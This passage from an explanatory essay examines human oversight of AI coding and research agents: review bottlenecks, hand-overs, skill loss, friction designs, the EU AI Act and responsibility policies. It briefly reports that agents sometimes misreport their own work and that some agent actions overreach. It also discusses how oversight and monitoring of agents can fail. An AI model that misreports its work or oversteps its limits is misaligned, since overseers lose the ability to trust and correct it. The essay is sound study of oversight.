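Their model combines AI output with human effort at each stage. Its key number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one can replace the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. A simplified version with a single stage shows what this implies. Let X be the amount of code and H the amount of human effort, both equal to 1 at the start, and give them equal weight (an assumption for this example). Output is then

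Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. Tripling the code without any more human effort raises output by 24%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. If the company triples the code and also doubles the human effort, or makes each reviewer twice as effective, output rises by 131%.

Review is probably not the only limit. A project that publishes a new version every month may keep that schedule and put more improvements into each version. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in four large marketplaces but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months, so there may be no demand for some of the extra software. Their data leave out most of the software that companies write for internal use, where review may work differently.

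### What automated reviewers can take over

When people can't review everything, a team can give some of the reviewing to AI. In a 2026 report from LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, 28% of respondents used AI tools for code review, up from 17% the year before.

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 open-source projects. The projects went from human reviewers to simple language-model reviewers and then to agents, which can look through the rest of the project and run tools. The time to a decision fell from 8.5 to 6.0 days per 1,000 lines of code in projects that adopted AI gradually, and from 10.4 to 5.9 in those that took up agents rapidly. It did not change significantly in projects that had relied heavily on the early language-model reviewers. This measure can also fall when pull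 requests get larger, because it divides time by size.

The reviews got faster but, by the paper's measure of quality, no better. The researchers counted "review smells," which are warning signs such as a very large change, a missing description, or one reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. Between 78% and 94% of reviews that involved AI had at least one smell, compared with 69% to 76% of purely human reviews. But most of the difference came from the smell for repeated use of the same reviewer, which any team triggers if it has one AI tool review everything. None of the smells measures whether a reviewer missed a defect, so the higher rate is weak evidence that AI makes reviews worse.

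People contributed little to the faster reviews, which is more worrying. When an agent started the review or several agents took part, the agents usually inspected the code and posted a summary, and a person replied with one short comment. One project merged a change after the person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me." Without reproducing the bug, this person couldn't check that it was gone and had judged only whether the fix was plausible.

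AI and human reviewers also comment on different things. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 conversations about specific lines of code. More than 95% of the AI agents' comments suggested improvements or pointed out defects. Human reviewers did this too, but they also asked why the author had made a choice, discussed tests and passed on knowledge about the project. Projects adopted 16.6% of the agents' code suggestions and 56.5% of those from people. Reading six suggestions to find a useful one may still be worthwhile if it prevents a serious bug.

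Automated reviewers are best suited to questions they can answer from the code or a written rule. They can check whether a program runs, follows the team's style, matches its specification or contains a common security hole. In the billing case, an AI reviewer might notice that the code miscounts days across time zones. It could also list every number that has no source in the project's documents, which would bring the 30-day limit to the owner's attention.

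An extra reviewer helps most if it doesn't miss the same defects as the earlier checks. Suppose the coding agent's tests catch 60% of defects and an AI reviewer also catches 60%. If their misses are independent, 16% of defects (0.4 × 0.4) get past both, but if they miss exactly the same defects, 40% do. In Zhong and colleagues' data on conversations, an agent reviewed agent-written code 928 times, and in 94% of those cases the code was its own.

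A team then has to choose what people will still read. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), a review of proposals and project rules, found 14 documents that favor ranking changes by risk. Some open-source projects restrict submissions instead. The Rust programming language project accepts AI-generated changes only for noncritical work, and only if the author discloses the use of AI and arranges the change in advance.

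He et al. recommend that companies decide beforehand which pull requests may skip human review and keep track of the code that people no longer read. Ranking changes by technical risk can miss other risks, such as a one-word change to a customer email that commits the company to something expensive.

### What a good hand-over contains

A hand-over is what the assistant returns with finished work so that someone can judge it. The failures above suggest what it should include. Most participants who missed a silent defect never tested for the right risk, so a reviewer needs to see which requirements the tests cover and which they don't. Some misread the evidence, so each result should appear beside the expected one. Developers who didn't write the code need to know where a mistake would do the most damage, and anyone reviewing a correction needs to know what has changed since the last review.

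With some invented details, hand-overs for the refund feature and for the manager's briefing on an office abroad might contain the following:

| What the reviewer needs | Refund feature | Briefing |
|---|---|---|
| The request, and any work beyond it | Add refunds; nothing else changed | Two pages for the board; the assistant added a section on tax |
| Choices, and who made them | 60 days for monthly and 14 for annual subscribers (the owner) | Include employment law (the manager); look five years ahead (the assistant) |
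| Evidence | Annual subscriber claims on day 45: expected "rejected," got "rejected" | The passage behind each figure |
| What nobody has checked | Refunds in foreign currencies | Whether the rent figure is current |
| Where a mistake matters most | The line that calculates the amount | The rent estimate |
| Changes since the last review | 12 lines that handle time zones | One new paragraph |
| How to undo it | Switch refunds off in the settings | Return to the saved earlier draft |

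Tang and colleagues found that agents sometimes misreport their own work, so the assistant shouldn't write the whole summary itself. The program that runs the model can list the changed files and copy the test results directly. A reviewer can also choose one test and write down the result she expects before reading the summary, so that the assistant's account doesn't determine what she looks for.

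Nobody seems to have tested such a hand-over as a whole. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research linking how agents describe their pull requests to how much people engage in review and whether projects merge the change. This link doesn't show that good descriptions help reviewers find defects, and a persuasive description of faulty code could make defects harder to find. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that tools should explain what passing checks establish and point out untested requirements, but they leave testing this to future work. Researchers could adapt their experiment by giving half the participants a list of untested requirements and comparing how many silent defects each half fixes.

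The list also has to be short, because supervisors already have a lot of agent-written text to read. A corrected typo may need one line, while the refund feature should get the full table.

### Checking a research report

The manager can choose checks that would come out differently if the briefing were wrong, even though she can't run it the way a developer runs a program. She can start by clicking on the links to see that the sources exist. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed realized how little they had been checking only when an AI cited an article that did not exist, which "snapped me out of it". But a real article may not support the sentence that cites it, so she also has to open the source and look for the claim.

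Even a correct quotation may not answer her question. Suppose the company wants an office near the airport, and the briefing puts the rent at $200,000 a year. Its source gives the same number, but for the city center. If she only checks that the numbers match, she will find no error. She also has to ask what the figure describes, when it was measured and whether it fits this decision.

She probably won't check every source. Suppose the briefing has 20 citations and 2 of them are wrong. If she picks 5 at random, her chance of finding at least one of the wrong ones is 1 − (18/20 × 17/19 × 16/18 × 15/17 × 14/16), or about 45%. A random sample gives her an idea of how careful the assistant was, but it leaves a good chance that a serious mistake gets through. She would do better to check every claim the recommendation depends on, which may be only three or four.

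She can find those claims by changing the numbers and seeing what happens to the conclusion. If the assistant recommends against the office because it would lose $50,000 a year, and the rent could be $60,000 lower, the recommendation depends on the rent. If the office would lose $500,000, she can skip the rent and check the larger items. The assistant can help by supplying its calculation in a form she can edit.

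None of this reveals what the briefing leaves out, such as the wishes of the staff. To catch omissions, she can first write down the three questions the board is most likely to ask, then read the briefing to see whether it answers them.

Some mistakes are visible only to a specialist. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) describes a physicist who supervised a coding agent and found an invalid physical calculation in a program that had passed its numerical tests. An employment lawyer might see that the briefing applies a rule for local companies to a foreign one. If the hand-over marks the paragraph that depends on employment law, the manager can send the lawyer only that paragraph and its sources, and ask whether the rule applies.

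## What a human in the loop needs: skill, authority and responsibility

An employment lawyer can spot a misapplied rule in a briefing because she has spent years applying such rules herself. If assistants do most of that work, future lawyers may not get the same practice. Engineers met this problem in factories and cockpits more than forty years ago.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial its human operator may become. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to check that the automatic system is working and take over when it isn't.

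Taking over requires skills that the operator no longer practices. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new output level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing above and below the target. Someone who has only watched the automatic system for years may perform like a beginner again. Operators also usually take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal.

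Knowledge fades in the same way. People easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it.

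Even a motivated person can't monitor for rare events for more than about half an hour, and operators required to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the company installed the computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can judge only whether the results seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task."

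Some of this applies less to AI agents. A developer rarely has to take over within seconds, and a stopped coding agent usually does no harm while she reads. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. But extra time helps the developer only if she understands the code, and she gained that understanding by doing work the agent now does.

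Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. The developer could similarly write one small feature by hand every two weeks. If that takes half a day, it uses 5% of her working time. Bainbridge also expected the most successful systems to need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would rarely get to practice on real problems.

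### The case that oversight weakens the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues take this argument further for AI agents and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer." People who delegate work to agents have fewer occasions to look for evidence, compare explanations or find their own mistakes, so they become worse at the judgments that supervision requires. They also have more material to judge, and approval fatigue makes them less likely to look closely.

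Mitchell and colleagues also describe the risk of a feedback loop, though they don't measure it. Companies often train or evaluate agents on signals such as user approval. If tired supervisors approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training can favor agents that produce more of it, which makes the next round of supervision harder.

Their remedies include deliberate friction, meaning steps that make a person think before accepting something. The supervisor might record her own answer before seeing the agent's, or have to name the assumption behind an approval. Interfaces could group related actions and help her regain an overview after time away. Employers could enforce breaks, rotate people between assisted and unassisted work, split long supervision jobs into shifts, and have everyone regularly do the underlying task without AI.

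They also suggest measuring oversight directly. If review times fall while approval rates stay the same, the reviewer's attention may be slipping. An employer could also plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the reviewer catches. But with only ten planted errors, a reviewer who catches 60% on average would catch four or fewer about one time in six, so one bad month is weak evidence of poor oversight. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance.

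They recommend that the person overseeing an agent should not benefit from approving its output. This fits poorly with ordinary use of agents, since a developer who delegates her own task wants it finished. A company can add an independent reviewer for important changes, but it probably can't afford one for every task.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three opposing views. One is that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. This shows that adapting is harder, but not that it is impossible. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed more silent defects after seeing how their earlier solutions performed, so timely feedback may help people adapt.

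Mitchell and colleagues agree with others that better explanations and logs are necessary, but not that they will solve the problem. They point out that explanations can be wrong or can increase trust without justification, and that no interface fixes an exhausting schedule. They also dispute the view that better-aligned AI will make oversight obsolete, because it relies on advances nobody has demonstrated and because a system serving people with conflicting needs will always fail some of them. Even a perfectly well-behaved agent could lack information it needs, such as the refund period the company wants.

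### What people learn when an AI does the work

Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiment of their own, and some of their evidence is self-reported. Several randomized studies have since tested whether people learn less when AI helps them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 regular Python programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with a code library none of them had used. Half had a chat assistant that could write the full solution. That group did not finish the tasks significantly faster, and it scored 17% lower on a quiz taken without AI immediately afterwards, with the largest gap on debugging questions. The programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which is probably how they learned to debug.

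Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four participants who had it write everything averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. Two others, who had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood it, averaged 86%. These groups were tiny. The participants also chose their own approach, so more curious people may have both asked better questions and learned more.

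In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) studied whether people understand their own code after an agent has written it. Fifty-four computer science students built a web-based variant of tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their files. The rest used a chatbot that supplied only generic snippets of five lines or fewer, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent group built more accurate games but did much worse on questions about their code.

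Both groups then extended their games using only the chatbot. The agent group did slightly better, apparently because they started with better code. When the researchers adjusted for that difference, the agent group did worse.

Carefully reviewing code helped students' comprehension less than writing it did. Seven students who accepted the agent's changes file by file averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, compared with 62% for six who let changes through automatically. The careful reviewers also tended to know more about web programming beforehand, which may explain part of that difference. They still scored below the chatbot group's average.

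Novices using the agent submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well. A manager therefore can't tell from finished work who can supervise an agent. To find out, she would have to ask people to explain the code or change it without the agent.

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, followed students for two days after they had worked with AI. They assigned 59 programming students either ChatGPT or ordinary web search for three exercises, balancing the groups by gender. These are the results for the 55 students they kept in the analysis:

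| Average result | ChatGPT | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the code | 89% | 69% |
| Recall immediately afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Share of the code students considered their own | 45% | 81% |

The gap in recall hardly changed over the two days, so the ChatGPT users seem to have learned less at the start rather than forgotten faster. They also felt that less than half of the code was theirs, which could be a problem for rules that require people to take responsibility for AI-assisted work.

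### Learning less and losing a skill

Learning less about a new library is different from losing an existing skill. A developer who has never written a refund function may fail to learn how one works. To show that an experienced developer's skill had declined, researchers would have to test her without AI before and after months of use and compare her with similar developers who kept working by hand, which none of these programming experiments did.

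The closest randomized evidence comes from experiments that lasted minutes rather than months. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments on fractions and reading with 1,222 people in total. In the first, people practiced fractions with or without an AI assistant and then solved three problems alone. Those who had used AI solved 57%, and the others solved 74%.

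The researchers excluded people who couldn't do fractions, but this may have inflated the gap, because someone with AI could pass the check without the skill. In the second experiment, they checked everyone's ability beforehand, and the gap was smaller, at 71% against 77%. People who said they had mainly asked for answers did worst, at 65%, while those who had asked for hints or clarification did about as well as people without AI. As with Shen and Tamkin's groups, people chose how to use the assistant. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles, where people who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone.

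Trials have had mixed results on whether AI assistants weaken people's skills. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews one with 211 participants in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI, and most of the gain remained a week later. In another, with about 1,000 high-school students, an ordinary chatbot improved performance in math practice but lowered later exam scores by 17%, while a version that gave hints instead of solutions produced no detectable loss. In a third, people who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. Fan concludes that no finding so far supports a claim that AI raises or lowers skill across whole populations.

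Longer-term data exist, but the people studied chose how to use AI. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. According to Fan's summary, signs of reliance on AI predicted smaller gains in skill among people who seemed to use it in place of practice, but not among those who used it alongside practice. Smaller gains are still slower improvement rather than decline. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes that short trials do not by themselves establish lasting skill loss.

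The evidence therefore supports only part of the argument by Mitchell and colleagues. People who let AI do an unfamiliar task tend to learn less from it, at least when they ask for answers. Long-term loss of skill among experienced supervisors is plausible, given Bainbridge's account, but unproven. Employers have the strongest reason to protect practice for junior staff and for senior staff who move to an unfamiliar language or field.

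### Making people think before they accept

Deliberate friction has a mixed record. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses an experiment that Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos published in 2021. Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, some of them wrong. One set of designs immediately showed the suggestion with an explanation. The others added friction by making people choose first, click to see the suggestion or wait 30 seconds for it.

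When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to replace, people without friction followed it 64% of the time and picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. With friction, they followed it 48% of the time and picked the right ingredient 27% of the time. People who had no AI picked the right ingredient 49% of the time, so friction recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestion. Friction also made the system seem more complex.

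Agents usually present something longer than a single suggestion. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of adding friction when people review AI plans for writing tasks, with drafts attached. The 214 participants reviewed five plans, three with a planted error. One group first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither.

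People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, but only the difference from the "what if" group was statistically significant. No kind of friction was clearly better than none. In a model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group had lower odds of judging a plan correctly than the group without friction. The paper's abstract nevertheless states that questions about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance." Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, so users' preferences are a poor basis for choosing a kind of friction.

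Friction has also failed with more serious decisions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three friction designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The designs were least useful for people who don't enjoy demanding thought, who may have needed them most.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends adding friction only where people tend to rely too much on AI. If a developer reviews 40 changes a day and each requires three minutes of extra questions, the questions take two hours. Limiting them to the four riskiest changes reduces that to 12 minutes. If her deadlines stay the same, questions about every change could leave her less time for the ones that matter most.

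Employers can also make it easier to disagree with the AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. People are therefore more likely to approve an AI's work when approval takes one click and rejection requires a written explanation.

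### What the EU AI Act requires

A skilled supervisor still needs the power to act on what she sees. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Depending on those circumstances, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

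- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organizations using high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, Article 14 requires two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, except in some police, border, migration and asylum work.

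These duties apply only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI used in areas listed in the Act, including hiring, education, credit scoring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The second is AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and lifts. A company's coding agent that adds refunds to a billing system would normally fall outside both groups. If the same company used an assistant to rank job applicants, Article 14 would normally apply.

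The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for the listed uses and August 2, 2027 for products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these duties until no later than December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for products. Anyone planning around the dates should check the amended text of the Act.

Article 14 requires more than a person in the process, because it makes the provider responsible for designing a system that the person can oversee. But some of its requirements are hard to test. A company can document that it warned a recruiter about automation bias, but the experiments on friction suggest that even strong prompting often fails to prevent that bias. Mitchell and colleagues object that governance rules rarely address whether people can meet such demands at each decision.

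### When the human is there to take the blame

Ben Green developed this objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot carry out the oversight these policies assign them. The policies can then do harm by making a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can point to the human who has the last word instead of showing that the algorithm is accurate or that the agency should use one.

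Suppose a recruiter has to check 400 AI-ranked applications in an eight-hour day. She has 72 seconds to read and check each one. She may override any ranking, so the company can tell rejected applicants that a human made the decision. If the ranking undervalues people who took time off to raise children, she is unlikely to notice the pattern while reviewing applications one at a time.

Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify its use and show evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public would then be able to review the plan and approve or reject it.

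Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and its makers. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of the paper's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame still fell on the operators.

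The billing developer could end up in a similar position. If the 30-day refund limit angers customers, the log will include her approvals but not the fact that nobody told her there was a choice.

Defenders of human oversight reply that an imperfect reviewer still prevents some harm. In Yan's experiment, people who decided on each action individually blocked about 60% of those that overreached. Defenders also argue that without a human who can reverse a decision, an applicant with unusual circumstances may have nobody to appeal to, and that responsibility can make people more careful. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, task and interface.

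These replies justify keeping a person who can change the outcome, but Green's objection still applies when a company uses that person as its main evidence that a system is safe. His demand for evidence fits Article 14's requirement that oversight be effective. The company could plant a few faulty rankings and count how many its recruiters catch at their normal pace. If they catch very few, it should fix the ranking, give recruiters more time or stop using the system, instead of reminding them to be vigilant.

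Elish's argument is compatible with sometimes holding people responsible for what an AI produces. A programmer who chooses to use an agent, has time to read its work and can decide not to submit it has real control, but a recruiter who has to approve 400 rankings a day doesn't.

### Rules that make a named person answer

Some software projects and conferences now require a person to take responsibility for AI-assisted work, partly because work can now take less time to produce than to review. If an agent can write a change in five minutes and a volunteer needs an hour to review it, one person can create 20 hours of reviewing in a morning. Requiring that person to read the work first shifts some of the effort back to them.

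LLVM, a project that produces widely used tools for building compilers, adopted a "human in the loop" policy in early 2026. Contributors may use AI, but they must read and review everything it generates before asking anyone else to review it, and they must be able to answer questions about it. They should disclose substantial AI-generated content. The policy bars agents that act in the project's spaces without human approval and forbids using AI on the simple tasks the project sets aside for newcomers to learn from.

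The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of the Linux operating system, requires every contributor to add a "Signed-off-by" line certifying that they have the right to submit the code under the project's license. An AI agent may not add that line. The human submitter has to review the generated code, check it against the license requirements and take full responsibility for it. An "Assisted-by" line should name the AI tool.

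In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the program committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, argues that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. In response, the 2027 rules allow authors to use AI but limit each author to five submissions and require a video for each paper in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names.

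| Rule | What the organizers can enforce | What they can't verify | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLVM | Close a change if its author can't answer questions; block unapproved agents | Whether the author read all of it, or got the answers from an AI | Contributors, especially beginners; reviewers who ask the questions |
| Linux kernel | Reject a change without a human's signature | Whether the signer understood the code or disclosed all AI use | The signer, who takes the legal and technical responsibility |
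| STOC 2027 | Count papers per author; require a video | Whether the speaker could explain the work without a script, or whether the coauthors understand it | Prolific authors and their coauthors; people who find it hard to present on video; the committee |

LLVM's rule comes closest to testing understanding, because a reviewer can ask an unexpected question. Balepur and colleagues assessed students similarly, by asking them about their own code. But asking questions takes reviewers' time, which the policy is meant to save. The kernel's rule takes less time to apply, but a signature records who is responsible without proving that they understood the change.

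The STOC video shows more than a signature does, although an author could read out an explanation that an AI had written. Watching the videos also takes time. The public list contained 1,665 submissions by November 2026, so if each video lasted ten minutes, watching them all would take about 278 hours. The five-paper limit is easy to enforce, but it restricts only the most prolific authors, and it may hurt a student whose supervisor has already reached it.

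Researchers make similar declarations in their papers. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) disclose that they used AI to search the literature and edit text, and state that they verified the content and take "full responsibility" for it. Bergh and Vassar had Claude Code write the program for their statistics, then tested it and compared its results with those of separate software. Their declaration is more useful to readers because it describes a check that could have exposed a mistake.

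A company could adopt a similar rule for the billing system, but it would need to name two people. The developer can answer for whether the code gives monthly subscribers 60 days, provided she has time to read and test it. Only the product's owner can answer for the choice of 60 days. If the company lists the developer as responsible for both, she takes the blame for a decision she had no authority to make.
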